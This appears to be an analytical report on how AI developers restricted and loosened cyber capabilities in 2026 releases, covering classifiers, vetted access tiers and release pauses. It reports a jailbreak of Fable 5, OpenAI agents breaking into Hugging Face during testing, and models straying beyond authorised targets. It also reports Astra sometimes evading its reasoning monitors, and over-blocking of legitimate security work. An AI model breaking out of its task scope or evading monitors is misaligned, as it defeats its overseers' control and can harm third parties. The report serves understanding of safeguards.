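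| US order, 12 June | Neither model | Neither model | A reported jailbreak | Tighter |
| Return of Fable 5, 1 July | Fable 5 with an extra classifier | Mythos 5, at first only for some US organisations | The government lifted its order | Tighter than on 9 June |
| Opus 5, 24 July | The model, including searches of source code for flaws | Fewer blocks | Much weaker than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws | Looser than Fable 5, slightly tighter than Opus 4.8 |
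| Opus 5.5, by early October | The model, with most cyber work blocked | Three levels of access, all including Mythos 5.1 | Dual-use risk | Unclear for the public, looser for vetted users |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Fable 5.2, with fewer blocks | Mythos 5.2 | An upgrade with safeguards that Anthropic considered as robust | Looser than Fable 5.1 |
| Release pause, disclosed 30 November | No new frontier models | Unclear | Classifiers not good enough for stronger models | Tighter for new models only |

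### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the affected line of code five million times without catching it. Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level soon and wanted defenders to have the capability first.

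Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could search their own code, test compiled programs without seeing the source, and run penetration tests. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

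This is the clearest recorded case of a jump in capability causing a restriction. Anthropic still planned to sell models of this class to the public once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable Opus model.

### Opus 4.7 and the first blocks

That model was Opus 4.7, which came out the following week. Anthropic had experimented with weakening the model's cyber skills during training, and it added classifiers that blocked risky requests. Opus 4.6, released in February, had no such blocks.

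Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divides the blocked work into two categories. Anthropic blocks work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, for all users. It also blocks dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but exempts security professionals who apply to its Cyber Verification Program and show a legitimate purpose.

Some customers therefore lost a service they already had. Anthropic's classifiers block requests by type of task, whether or not older models could already do the task. A penetration tester who switched from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 could find that a classifier now blocked routine work that the older model had done well.

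### One model under two names

In its 2 June post, Anthropic wrote that a general release of Mythos-level capability would need very robust safeguards. It said it had "yet to develop" them and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had done so either. A week later it released Fable 5 to everyone and called the safeguards robust enough. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before the launch, so the work may have been nearly finished by 2 June. Still, the two statements make it hard to tell what standard the safeguards had to meet.

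Anthropic built Fable's cyber classifiers to catch exploitation and other stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance and moving through a network. Fable made no progress in Anthropic's cyber tests with the classifiers on, though nobody in those tests was trying to evade the safeguards. In a separate bug bounty, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. They found none, but the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial.

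Anthropic also gave the classifiers a much larger safety margin than at any earlier launch, so they blocked many requests that the company knew were probably harmless. It also began storing all business traffic with Fable and Mythos for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests, and acknowledged that this had real downsides for its relationships with customers.

Glasswing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards of this kind and cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. The public gained a much stronger model for programming, research and office work, but most people were no better off for cyber work, because Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable's classifiers flagged.

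### The June order

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It kept its other models running, so Glasswing partners could presumably go back to Mythos Preview.

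The government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed the cause was a report of a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way of prompting Fable 5 that led it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

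Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and older models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work that fell within the safety margin.

Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all frontier model releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it used a transparent process set out in law.

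Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also produced more false positives. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

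The restrictions on Fable 5 therefore tightened although the model had not changed. If Anthropic's tests were sound, attackers had gained nothing from the jailbreak either. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its product was safe, but the security specialists who wrote to the government in June reached the same conclusion about the jailbreak.

Anthropic maintains a safety margin by blocking harmless requests that are close to dangerous ones, so that a minor jailbreak will unlock only harmless work. After the episode, even a minor jailbreak could take the product off the market, so Anthropic had to guard the margin as well, which interrupted honest users more often. A developer in that position has a reason to keep adding restrictions even if its models never improve.

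### Opus 5

Anthropic loosened some restrictions in its next release, Opus 5. Some users had complained that Fable 5's guardrails made it less useful for programming and security work, as Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5 with feature that lets users toggle* (2026) reported in July. Anthropic let everyone use Opus 5 to find vulnerabilities in source code. Its classifiers still blocked exploit generation, penetration testing and searches for flaws in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more likely to be the work of attackers. Anthropic also did not apply the 30-day storage rule to Opus 5.

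Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes the model's cyber safeguards as similar to those of Opus 4.8, with stronger guardrails on a narrow range of cyber tasks. The system card describes them as the same as Fable 5's, with one change to permit work on vulnerabilities in source code. Both descriptions can be true if Fable 5's classifiers mostly stopped people who were checking source code. Anthropic's estimate that Opus 5's classifiers would intervene about 85% less often fits this explanation.

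Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities, but far worse at exploiting them. That gap seems to be why Anthropic was more lenient with it. As a result, in late July anyone could search source code for vulnerabilities with nearly the skill that Anthropic had offered to only about 50 organisations in April. Customers could also do more to check their code for flaws with Opus 5 than with Fable 5, even though Fable 5 was more expensive.

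Companies and researchers already in the Cyber Verification Program got a version of Opus 5 with fewer restrictions on the day of the launch.

### Opus 5.5 and three levels of trusted access

In August Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to more defenders, without letting them prompt it freely, by putting it inside Claude Security, a product for business customers that scans code and suggests patches. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* noted that a human expert still had to approve every change to the code. Members of the Cyber Verification Program could use only Opus and Sonnet models.

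Opus 5.5 made the distinction between the Opus and Mythos lines less useful. With its safeguards off, it scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a test of long, multi-stage attacks, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. It was also slightly better at rediscovering known vulnerabilities. Anthropic had treated Opus as the safer line for testing its safeguards. Now an Opus model that anyone could buy had more cyber capability than the Mythos model reserved for vetted customers, and only its safeguards kept the public from using that capability.

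In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) described the safeguards on Opus 5.5 and its other public models as "conservative" and said they block most cyber work. Yet that month's edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) told customers that anyone could still review code, patch known problems and find vulnerabilities in their own source code. That is close to what Opus 5 allowed, so it is unclear whether the public restrictions became tighter. The word "own" is new, but classifiers can seldom determine who owns code.

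Vetted users benefited on 6 October, when Anthropic replaced its verification programme's single level of access with three and made Mythos models available at every level. The December edition of *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
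| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Independent researchers, bug bounty hunters and open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access if they have a paid plan and a government photo ID. This partly answers the objection that vetting helps only large organisations. Access for exploit development is harder to get. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and show evidence of recent work. Anthropic warned in December that these reviews were taking longer than two weeks because of high demand.

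Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners to Specialized Access. It still forbids some activities at every access level, including extortion and attacks that knock a service offline. It is also more cautious about applicants whose customers are mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies. Approved users may still run into blocks on work their level permits.

As Anthropic admitted more people, it also added requirements for members. They must let Anthropic store their traffic, unless they already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos. From 15 December, even the lowest level requires phishing-resistant login methods and no longer allows long-lived access keys. These rules address the risk that an attacker steals an honest member's access, which vetting cannot address.

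### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic had upgraded the pair to version 5.1 by the start of September, when Kelly (2026) covered the release in *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. The second upgrade followed on 9 November, and Anthropic kept the same arrangement (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Mythos 5.2 was a large advance over Mythos 5.1. It scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, nearly 15 points higher, and rediscovered 89.6% of a set of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, up from 78.3%. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) quoted Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, as saying that each successive Claude model run on Firefox had left fewer and subtler bugs, yet Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's results. This suggests that Firefox had not run out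 of flaws by November, though Grinstead was speaking as a satisfied customer and didn't say how many serious flaws the model found.

Fable 5.2, the public version, was more capable than Fable 5.1 but blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests in early tests. Anthropic considered its safeguards just as robust. If that is right, Anthropic had improved its classifiers enough to offer better service with the same protection.

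The remaining interruptions, however, meant a larger drop in capability. Anthropic still sent flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, as it had in June, although it had moved flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Opus 4.8 therefore works much like an absolute ceiling for flagged cyber requests, and with each upgrade to Fable, customers whose requests it flags fall further behind those whose requests it answers. Anthropic could narrow the gap by choosing a newer fallback, but it may have held back partly because Opus 5 is good at finding flaws.

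Business customers outside the verification programme could also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which gave them most of the model's benefit for checking code but did not let them plan an attack.

### The November pause

Three weeks later Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had "recently" stopped the general release of new frontier models, which pushed back some launches. The company wanted to improve its misuse classifiers first because it had found them "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Johnson (2026) quoted the passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Johnson also reported a six-week delay to give researchers time to develop new protections, and said Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

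The pause probably began after 9 November, because Fable 5.2 came out that day. Existing models stayed on sale, so no customer lost a service. Amodei tied the end of the pause to better classifiers, but he did not name the delayed models or describe the standard clearly enough for an outsider to check when the classifiers had met it.

On 9 November Anthropic called its safeguards as robust as before, but by the end of the month it considered them inadequate for its next model. The two judgements are consistent if more capable models need stronger safeguards. Anthropic appears to have reasoned that it must let fewer attacks through when each successful attack does more harm, and to have found that its classifiers had not improved fast enough.

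The pause is therefore the best evidence in Anthropic's record for the view that restrictions must grow, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about cyber capability. First, Anthropic's misuse classifiers also cover biology, and Amodei did not say which of them fell short. Second, he presented the company's voluntary steps as demonstrating the principles he wants in legislation, so Anthropic had a political reason to hold back in addition to the models' risk.

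### How far the record supports a trend

Anthropic kept its restrictions on generating exploits but loosened those on finding vulnerabilities. It blocked the public from generating exploits with every major model it released from Opus 4.7 onwards, so the deployment ceiling for that work hardly moved. The ceiling for finding vulnerabilities rose considerably once Opus 5 could search source code. This matches the forecast that developers would relax limits on finding vulnerabilities well before limits on exploiting them.

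Fable 5.2 was more capable than Fable 5.1 but blocked less, so a more capable model doesn't always have to come with worse service. This conclusion holds only if the safeguards stayed as strong, and the evidence for that is Anthropic's own assessment. If the new classifiers let more attacks through, Anthropic loosened its safety limit instead of meeting it more efficiently.

The loosening is weaker evidence that restrictions will level off. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with a larger safety margin than it needed and promised to narrow it, so blocks were likely to fall over the next five months whatever happened to capability. A developer can remove such an excess only once. Competition may also have contributed, since GLM-5.3 became freely available in September and made some of what Anthropic was withholding easier to get elsewhere.

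Alternatively, restrictions may tighten sharply when a model makes a large advance, then ease as the developer learns to target them better. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 fit the tightening phase, and Opus 5 and Fable 5.2 fit the easing phase. The pause could be the start of another cycle. But one and a half cycles are too few to establish a pattern, and the US order in June doesn't fit because no new capability preceded it.

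Anthropic's published figures do not settle the matter either, because they do not form a single series. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1. The figures measure how often the classifiers intervened, which also depends on what customers asked for. A drop could be partly due to security professionals moving to the verification programme or giving up asking.

The first model that Anthropic releases after the pause will be more informative than any of these figures. If it is clearly better at cyber attacks than Mythos 5.2 and its public version blocks no more legitimate work than Fable 5.2, Anthropic will have met a higher standard through better classifiers and a few months' delay. If the public version again has an oversized safety margin, customers will have had to accept both a delay and more restricted service to get the better model.

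## What OpenAI and other developers have restricted, release by release

OpenAI ties its cyber restrictions to named thresholds more directly than Anthropic does, so its releases better show what happens when a model reaches one. During 2026 its models passed the "High" threshold and then the "Critical" one. OpenAI released models at both levels, gradually strengthening the public safeguards and giving vetted customers increasingly permissive versions.

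| Release or event | What the public got | What vetted users got | Trigger | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February | The model, with classifiers looking for cyber misuse | Fewer blocks after an identity check | OpenAI could not rule out High capability | Tighter for the public |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, 14 April | Nothing new | A version that refuses less, at first for a few hundred users | Preparation for stronger models | Looser for vetted users |
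| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, April and May | GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards | Two levels of wider access | Refusals of authorised work | Looser for vetted users |
| Astra delay, 7 August | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability | Tighter |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, 10 August | Nothing new | Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red | Defenders' complaints about refusals | Looser for vetted users |
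| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | The model without its most advanced cyber functions | Those functions, at first for a small group of testers | Critical rating | Tighter |
| GPT-6 Cyber, 5 November | Nothing | The model, at first for selected customers | A permissive model rated Critical | Looser for vetted users |

### The first High models

In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach High cyber capability, and promised a trusted access programme for defenders. It had not yet decided which capabilities to offer everyone and which to restrict.

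Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High. According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but applied the safeguards because it could not rule this out. A developer that acts on doubt restricts a model sooner than one that waits for proof, so the date of a restriction depends on both what the model can do and how good the developer's tests are.

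OpenAI trained the public version to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests for help stealing passwords, and used classifiers to look for suspicious activity. It warned that these measures could also affect programmers and security staff. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced exceptions for these users. Individuals who verified their identity would meet fewer blocks, and security teams could ask to join an invitation-only group with more permissive models. OpenAI expected many capable models, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon, and wanted defenders to have its best models first.

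### Models trained to refuse less

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model that refuses less security work and can analyse compiled software without the source code. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity* reported that a few hundred users would get access first. OpenAI was also expanding the wider programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

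OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI preferred to rely on identity checks and other evidence of trustworthiness, which it hoped to automate. It expected versions of its existing safeguards to be good enough for its next, more powerful models, and thought it would need more extensive ones only in the long term. Less than four months later, it was delaying Astra to strengthen its safeguards.

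By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access to GPT-5.5. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. A customer wants an exploit for the flaw to check that a patch works. The public version of GPT-5.5 refuses, and may offer to write a scanner for vulnerable versions instead. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber will also attack a live website.

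The React flaw had been public for five months when OpenAI published this example, so the public version's refusal does not fit a relative ceiling. In this case at least, OpenAI withheld exploit writing as a category of work, much as Anthropic does.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. It gave a preview to organisations that defend critical infrastructure. In June it released an update that was also better at finding and fixing flaws. CyberMaterial reported that only about 30 partners got this version at first.

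### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

In August OpenAI added two tiers to Daybreak, its programme for defenders. Daybreak Blue offers general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the separate classifiers that screen cyber requests from the public. OpenAI recommends it for checking code, analysing malware and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red offers specialised cyber models for work such as exploit development and penetration testing.

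OpenAI measured the difference by testing how often each model would carry out advanced requests, such as linking several exploits or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference to these requests, because Sol itself still refused them. A defender with Daybreak Blue would notice the benefit in more routine work. The test measured whether a model complied with a request, not whether the exploit it produced worked.

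GPT-5.6-Cyber scored high because OpenAI made it refuse less often after security researchers complained about repeated refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that many defenders had the same trouble with other leading models. OpenAI loosened its restrictions three days after it announced that Astra might be Critical, so it was tightening them for some users while loosening them for others.

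It also attached conditions to the wider access. From 1 September, every individual in Daybreak needed a hardware security key, a small physical device for logging in.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, in one of the company's test environments. OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its public products against the same behaviour and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. If so, the weakness was in how OpenAI tested models, not in its public products.

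Most of the resulting changes were internal. OpenAI immediately paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, and reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It isolated model-written code more strictly and began rearranging its networks so that one break-in would not give access to the internet or other internal systems. It had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal deployments it considered riskiest, but now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools.

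One consequence customers noticed was a similar monitor on the public version of Astra, which OpenAI added to catch the model doing something nobody had authorised. The monitor can pause or stop a task even if the customer's request was harmless. Unlike a misuse classifier, it guards against the model rather than the user, so OpenAI needs it even for customers it knows and trusts.

### Astra's delay and release

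OpenAI decided on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and told the public the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter controls, which included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the model's parameters. It may have thought a partial pause was enough because its framework requires a halt only until it has specified safeguards, and it listed these controls in the same announcement.

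The reason for the two-week pause in training is less clear. Fortune pointed to the framework's commitment and reported OpenAI's statement that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident "specifically", but two weeks later OpenAI described the pause as a response to that incident. The incident and the Critical rating both required tighter security within a few weeks of each other, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the delay the rating caused. The largest training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

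OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the flaws during training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent V8 flaws. Astra succeeded much more often than Sol while using far fewer tokens, and for one exploit it found and used two zero-days. In tests led by human experts, Astra built an attack on a hardened browser. When someone opened a web file, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In a hardened operating system, Astra combined several new flaws to give an ordinary user administrator rights.

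The rating still required judgement, because the zero-day part of the definition refers to "many" hardened systems. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reported that Astra did not get past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own challenges. A less cautious company might have decided the model fell short of Critical.

Two days after confirming the rating, OpenAI released Astra. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that Daybreak customers would get it first, then Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the general release version could do defensive work, but that OpenAI reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers.

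OpenAI had also trained Astra to refuse more reliably. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the models' own refusals, and OpenAI's classifiers may stop some of the remaining requests. But attackers can also try again. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once, and would almost certainly get past Sol's.

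Astra's limits vary among users outside the trusted access programme. The model refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

Monitoring became a weaker safeguard with Astra. OpenAI's monitors read the model's written reasoning, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI judged the release acceptable partly because Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules. If later models become still harder to monitor, OpenAI will have to rely more on the models behaving well or find another way to check them.

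The Critical rating also delayed access to Astra's advanced functions for many vetted defenders, whom the trusted access programme was meant to serve. On the day of the launch, OpenAI promised $1 billion for subsidised access, training and support in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. In early November, it was still extending early access to Astra, through Daybreak Blue, to more organisations and individual researchers.

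### GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, was OpenAI's fourth specialised cyber model of the year and its first with a Critical rating. At first, only selected customers in the Daybreak Red tier could use it. OpenAI planned to admit the rest of the tier within weeks, and created a separate group within it for defenders of critical infrastructure. By default, API requests had to come from approved networks.

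On the same day, OpenAI began opening the previous model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to every Daybreak Red customer. It had handled GPT-5.4-Cyber similarly, starting with a small group and planning to add more. For vetted users, then, the restriction on any one model tends to be temporary, but a newer model with tighter access soon follows.

Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* that the new model also came with stricter conditions, including further identity and account checks, extra monitoring, and more frequent contact between the model and OpenAI when a customer asks for something high-risk.

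OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets that a customer has authorised. It tested this by giving the model a hard task surrounded by other services that were deliberately easy to break into. GPT-6 Cyber strayed outside its task in 0.07% of runs without safety instructions and in none with them. GPT-5.6-Cyber strayed in 5.51% of runs without the instructions. This matters for trusted access because an honest penetration tester could still cause harm if the model attacked the wrong company's server.

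It is less clear how much more capability customers get by accepting these conditions. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. Riley reported that Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks, where GPT-6 Cyber was better. Irregular's findings suggest that the specialised model's main benefit to customers may be that it refuses fewer requests.

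Trusted access also led to a dispute over data. In late October, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members with personal accounts that it would use their session data to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some members feared that OpenAI would use their work to compete with them. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that members could still opt out of model training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. Anthropic had already faced similar objections to storing Fable and Mythos traffic. Both companies want to monitor their most trusted customers more closely because those customers have the fewest automatic blocks.

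In mid-November OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest test network on all 12 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for tests of High and Critical capability in biology, but its threshold tests for cybersecurity cover only Critical. OpenAI evidently now takes it as given that a flagship model has High cyber capability, and before long it may do the same for Critical.

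### Beyond the highest threshold

OpenAI delayed Astra and changed the terms of its release because the model reached the top threshold, but still released it 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. The release was consistent with OpenAI's framework.

A model's capability determined how strong its safeguards had to be, but OpenAI decided who could use it according to how readily it would help with an attack. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber are both rated Critical, yet Astra is on general sale and GPT-6 Cyber is available only to approved customers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber are both rated High, yet Sol completes 1.5% of advanced requests and GPT-5.6-Cyber completes 95%.

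OpenAI's Critical rating has a lower limit but no upper one, so a model that can barely break into hardened systems would get the same rating as one that can do so in minutes. OpenAI would still have to decide whether its safeguards were good enough for the stronger model, but outsiders would have no higher named level to watch for and no advance commitment about what OpenAI must do when a model reaches it.

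The framework also does not put a number on "sufficiently minimize", its standard for releasing a Critical model. If a successor to Astra refused the same share of jailbreak attempts, but each successful one could do ten times as much damage, outsiders could not tell from the framework whether OpenAI should block more, delay the release or release the model on the same terms.

OpenAI seems to recognise the problem, and wrote in August that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It could add a level above Critical, but the same problem would return once a model reached that level. A standard that limited expected harm, or how often safeguards may fail at a given level of danger, would apply to models of any capability, but it would be much harder to measure.

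### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Google's single cyber threshold likewise has no level above it. Like its two American rivals, Google has used staged release. Riley reported that Google gave vetted defenders first access to Gemini 4 Argon in September. The staged release does not show that Google thought the model had reached the threshold, since companies can stage releases voluntarily.

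According to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system during outside testing. An independent testing company had misconfigured the test, which allowed the model to reach the internet. The incident is a reason to secure tests better, but it isn't evidence of what Meta lets its customers do. None of the cases in this section shows how xAI, the developer of the Grok models, limits cyber work. This lack of evidence doesn't mean that Meta or xAI has no restrictions.

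Among Chinese developers, Z.ai is the clearest example of a staged release. In August, it gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners before publishing the model's parameters. The partners had a short head start, but publication gave everyone else the same access, and Z.ai can no longer limit the model to vetted users. Other Chinese companies, such as Moonshot, may stage their releases differently or not at all.

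### How OpenAI's record compares with Anthropic's

OpenAI wrote in September that it had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February. Anthropic let the public do more with Opus 5 than with Fable 5, and reported that Fable 5.2 blocked fewer requests than its predecessor. OpenAI's record therefore fits better than Anthropic's with the view that safeguards must grow with capability. But stronger safeguards do not always make the service worse, and OpenAI's refusal rates on jailbreak tests do not measure how often honest customers are blocked.

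OpenAI and Anthropic were more alike in how they treated vetted users. Over the year, both admitted more people and permitted more kinds of work, while asking for stronger logins and more access to customers' data. OpenAI opened its programme to individuals sooner. In April it was preparing to admit thousands of them, while Anthropic was offering Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. However, Mythos Preview was probably the more dangerous model to share.

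Their public releases also had similar terms. Anthropic delayed public access to a model of Mythos Preview's class by nine weeks, and OpenAI held Astra back for about four weeks after its warning. Each then sold its model to the public but reserved the most dangerous cyber functions for vetted customers. Only OpenAI was following a named threshold, which suggests that the state of each company's safeguards influenced the timing and terms more than the wording of its framework did.

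## How much legitimate work the safeguards block

A developer could avoid interrupting customers by building a model that lacks dangerous cyber skills. Anthropic tried this with several Opus models in 2026, but the models became good at finding security flaws anyway. Anthropic therefore relies mainly on classifiers, which interrupt some legitimate work because they can't always tell legitimate requests from attacks.

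### Leaving cyber skills out of training

Anthropic tried to weaken Opus 4.7's cyber skills during training and seems to have held them roughly level. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model similar to Opus 4.6 at cyber work and well behind Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7's other abilities improved. The Decoder reported that accuracy on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1% to 80.6%. Cyber skill usually rises along with general skill, so the flat result suggests the attempt had some effect. To measure that effect properly, Anthropic would have had to train a second copy of the model in the usual way.

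Anthropic avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Opus 5 still improved substantially at them, which Anthropic attributed to the model becoming more capable in general. The Opus 5 system card gives these scores, all with safeguards off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
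| Firefox 147: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: nine of its challenges | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Anthropic built the OSS-Fuzz test from programs in Google's project of the same name. The model gets about 830 entry points and no hint about where a flaw might be. A memory-safety crash counts as finding a flaw, but a complete exploit has to take control of what the program does next. In the Firefox test, the model starts from crashes that an older Claude model found and has to turn one of them into a working exploit.

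Neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5 had cyber training, yet Opus 5 found a flaw in twice the share of targets that Opus 4.8 did. This is probably because finding flaws takes much the same skill as ordinary debugging.

The near tie between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may make Opus 5 look better than it is. Mythos 5.1 later scored 78.7% on the same measure, slightly below both of them, although Anthropic found it clearly better at writing exploits. The three models differ greatly at exploitation, so they probably scored alike at finding flaws because they had reached the top of what this test can measure.

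Opus 5 was much further behind at exploitation, but it had improved quickly there too, from 22 Firefox exploits to 131 in one generation. The missing training may not explain all of the remaining gap. Opus 5 costs half as much as Mythos 5, so it could be a smaller model. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 and found it about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking whole networks. It completed "The Last Ones" in 8 of 10 attempts. On a newer 23-step network with some basic defences, its best attempt reached step 22, one step further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models.

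Leaving cyber tasks out of training seems to affect ordinary customers little. It doesn't interrupt anyone's work, and Opus 5 matched or beat Fable 5 on several tests of programming and office work. But general improvement made up for much of the missing practice within one generation. The method can delay dangerous skills but, on this evidence, cannot hold them at a fixed level.

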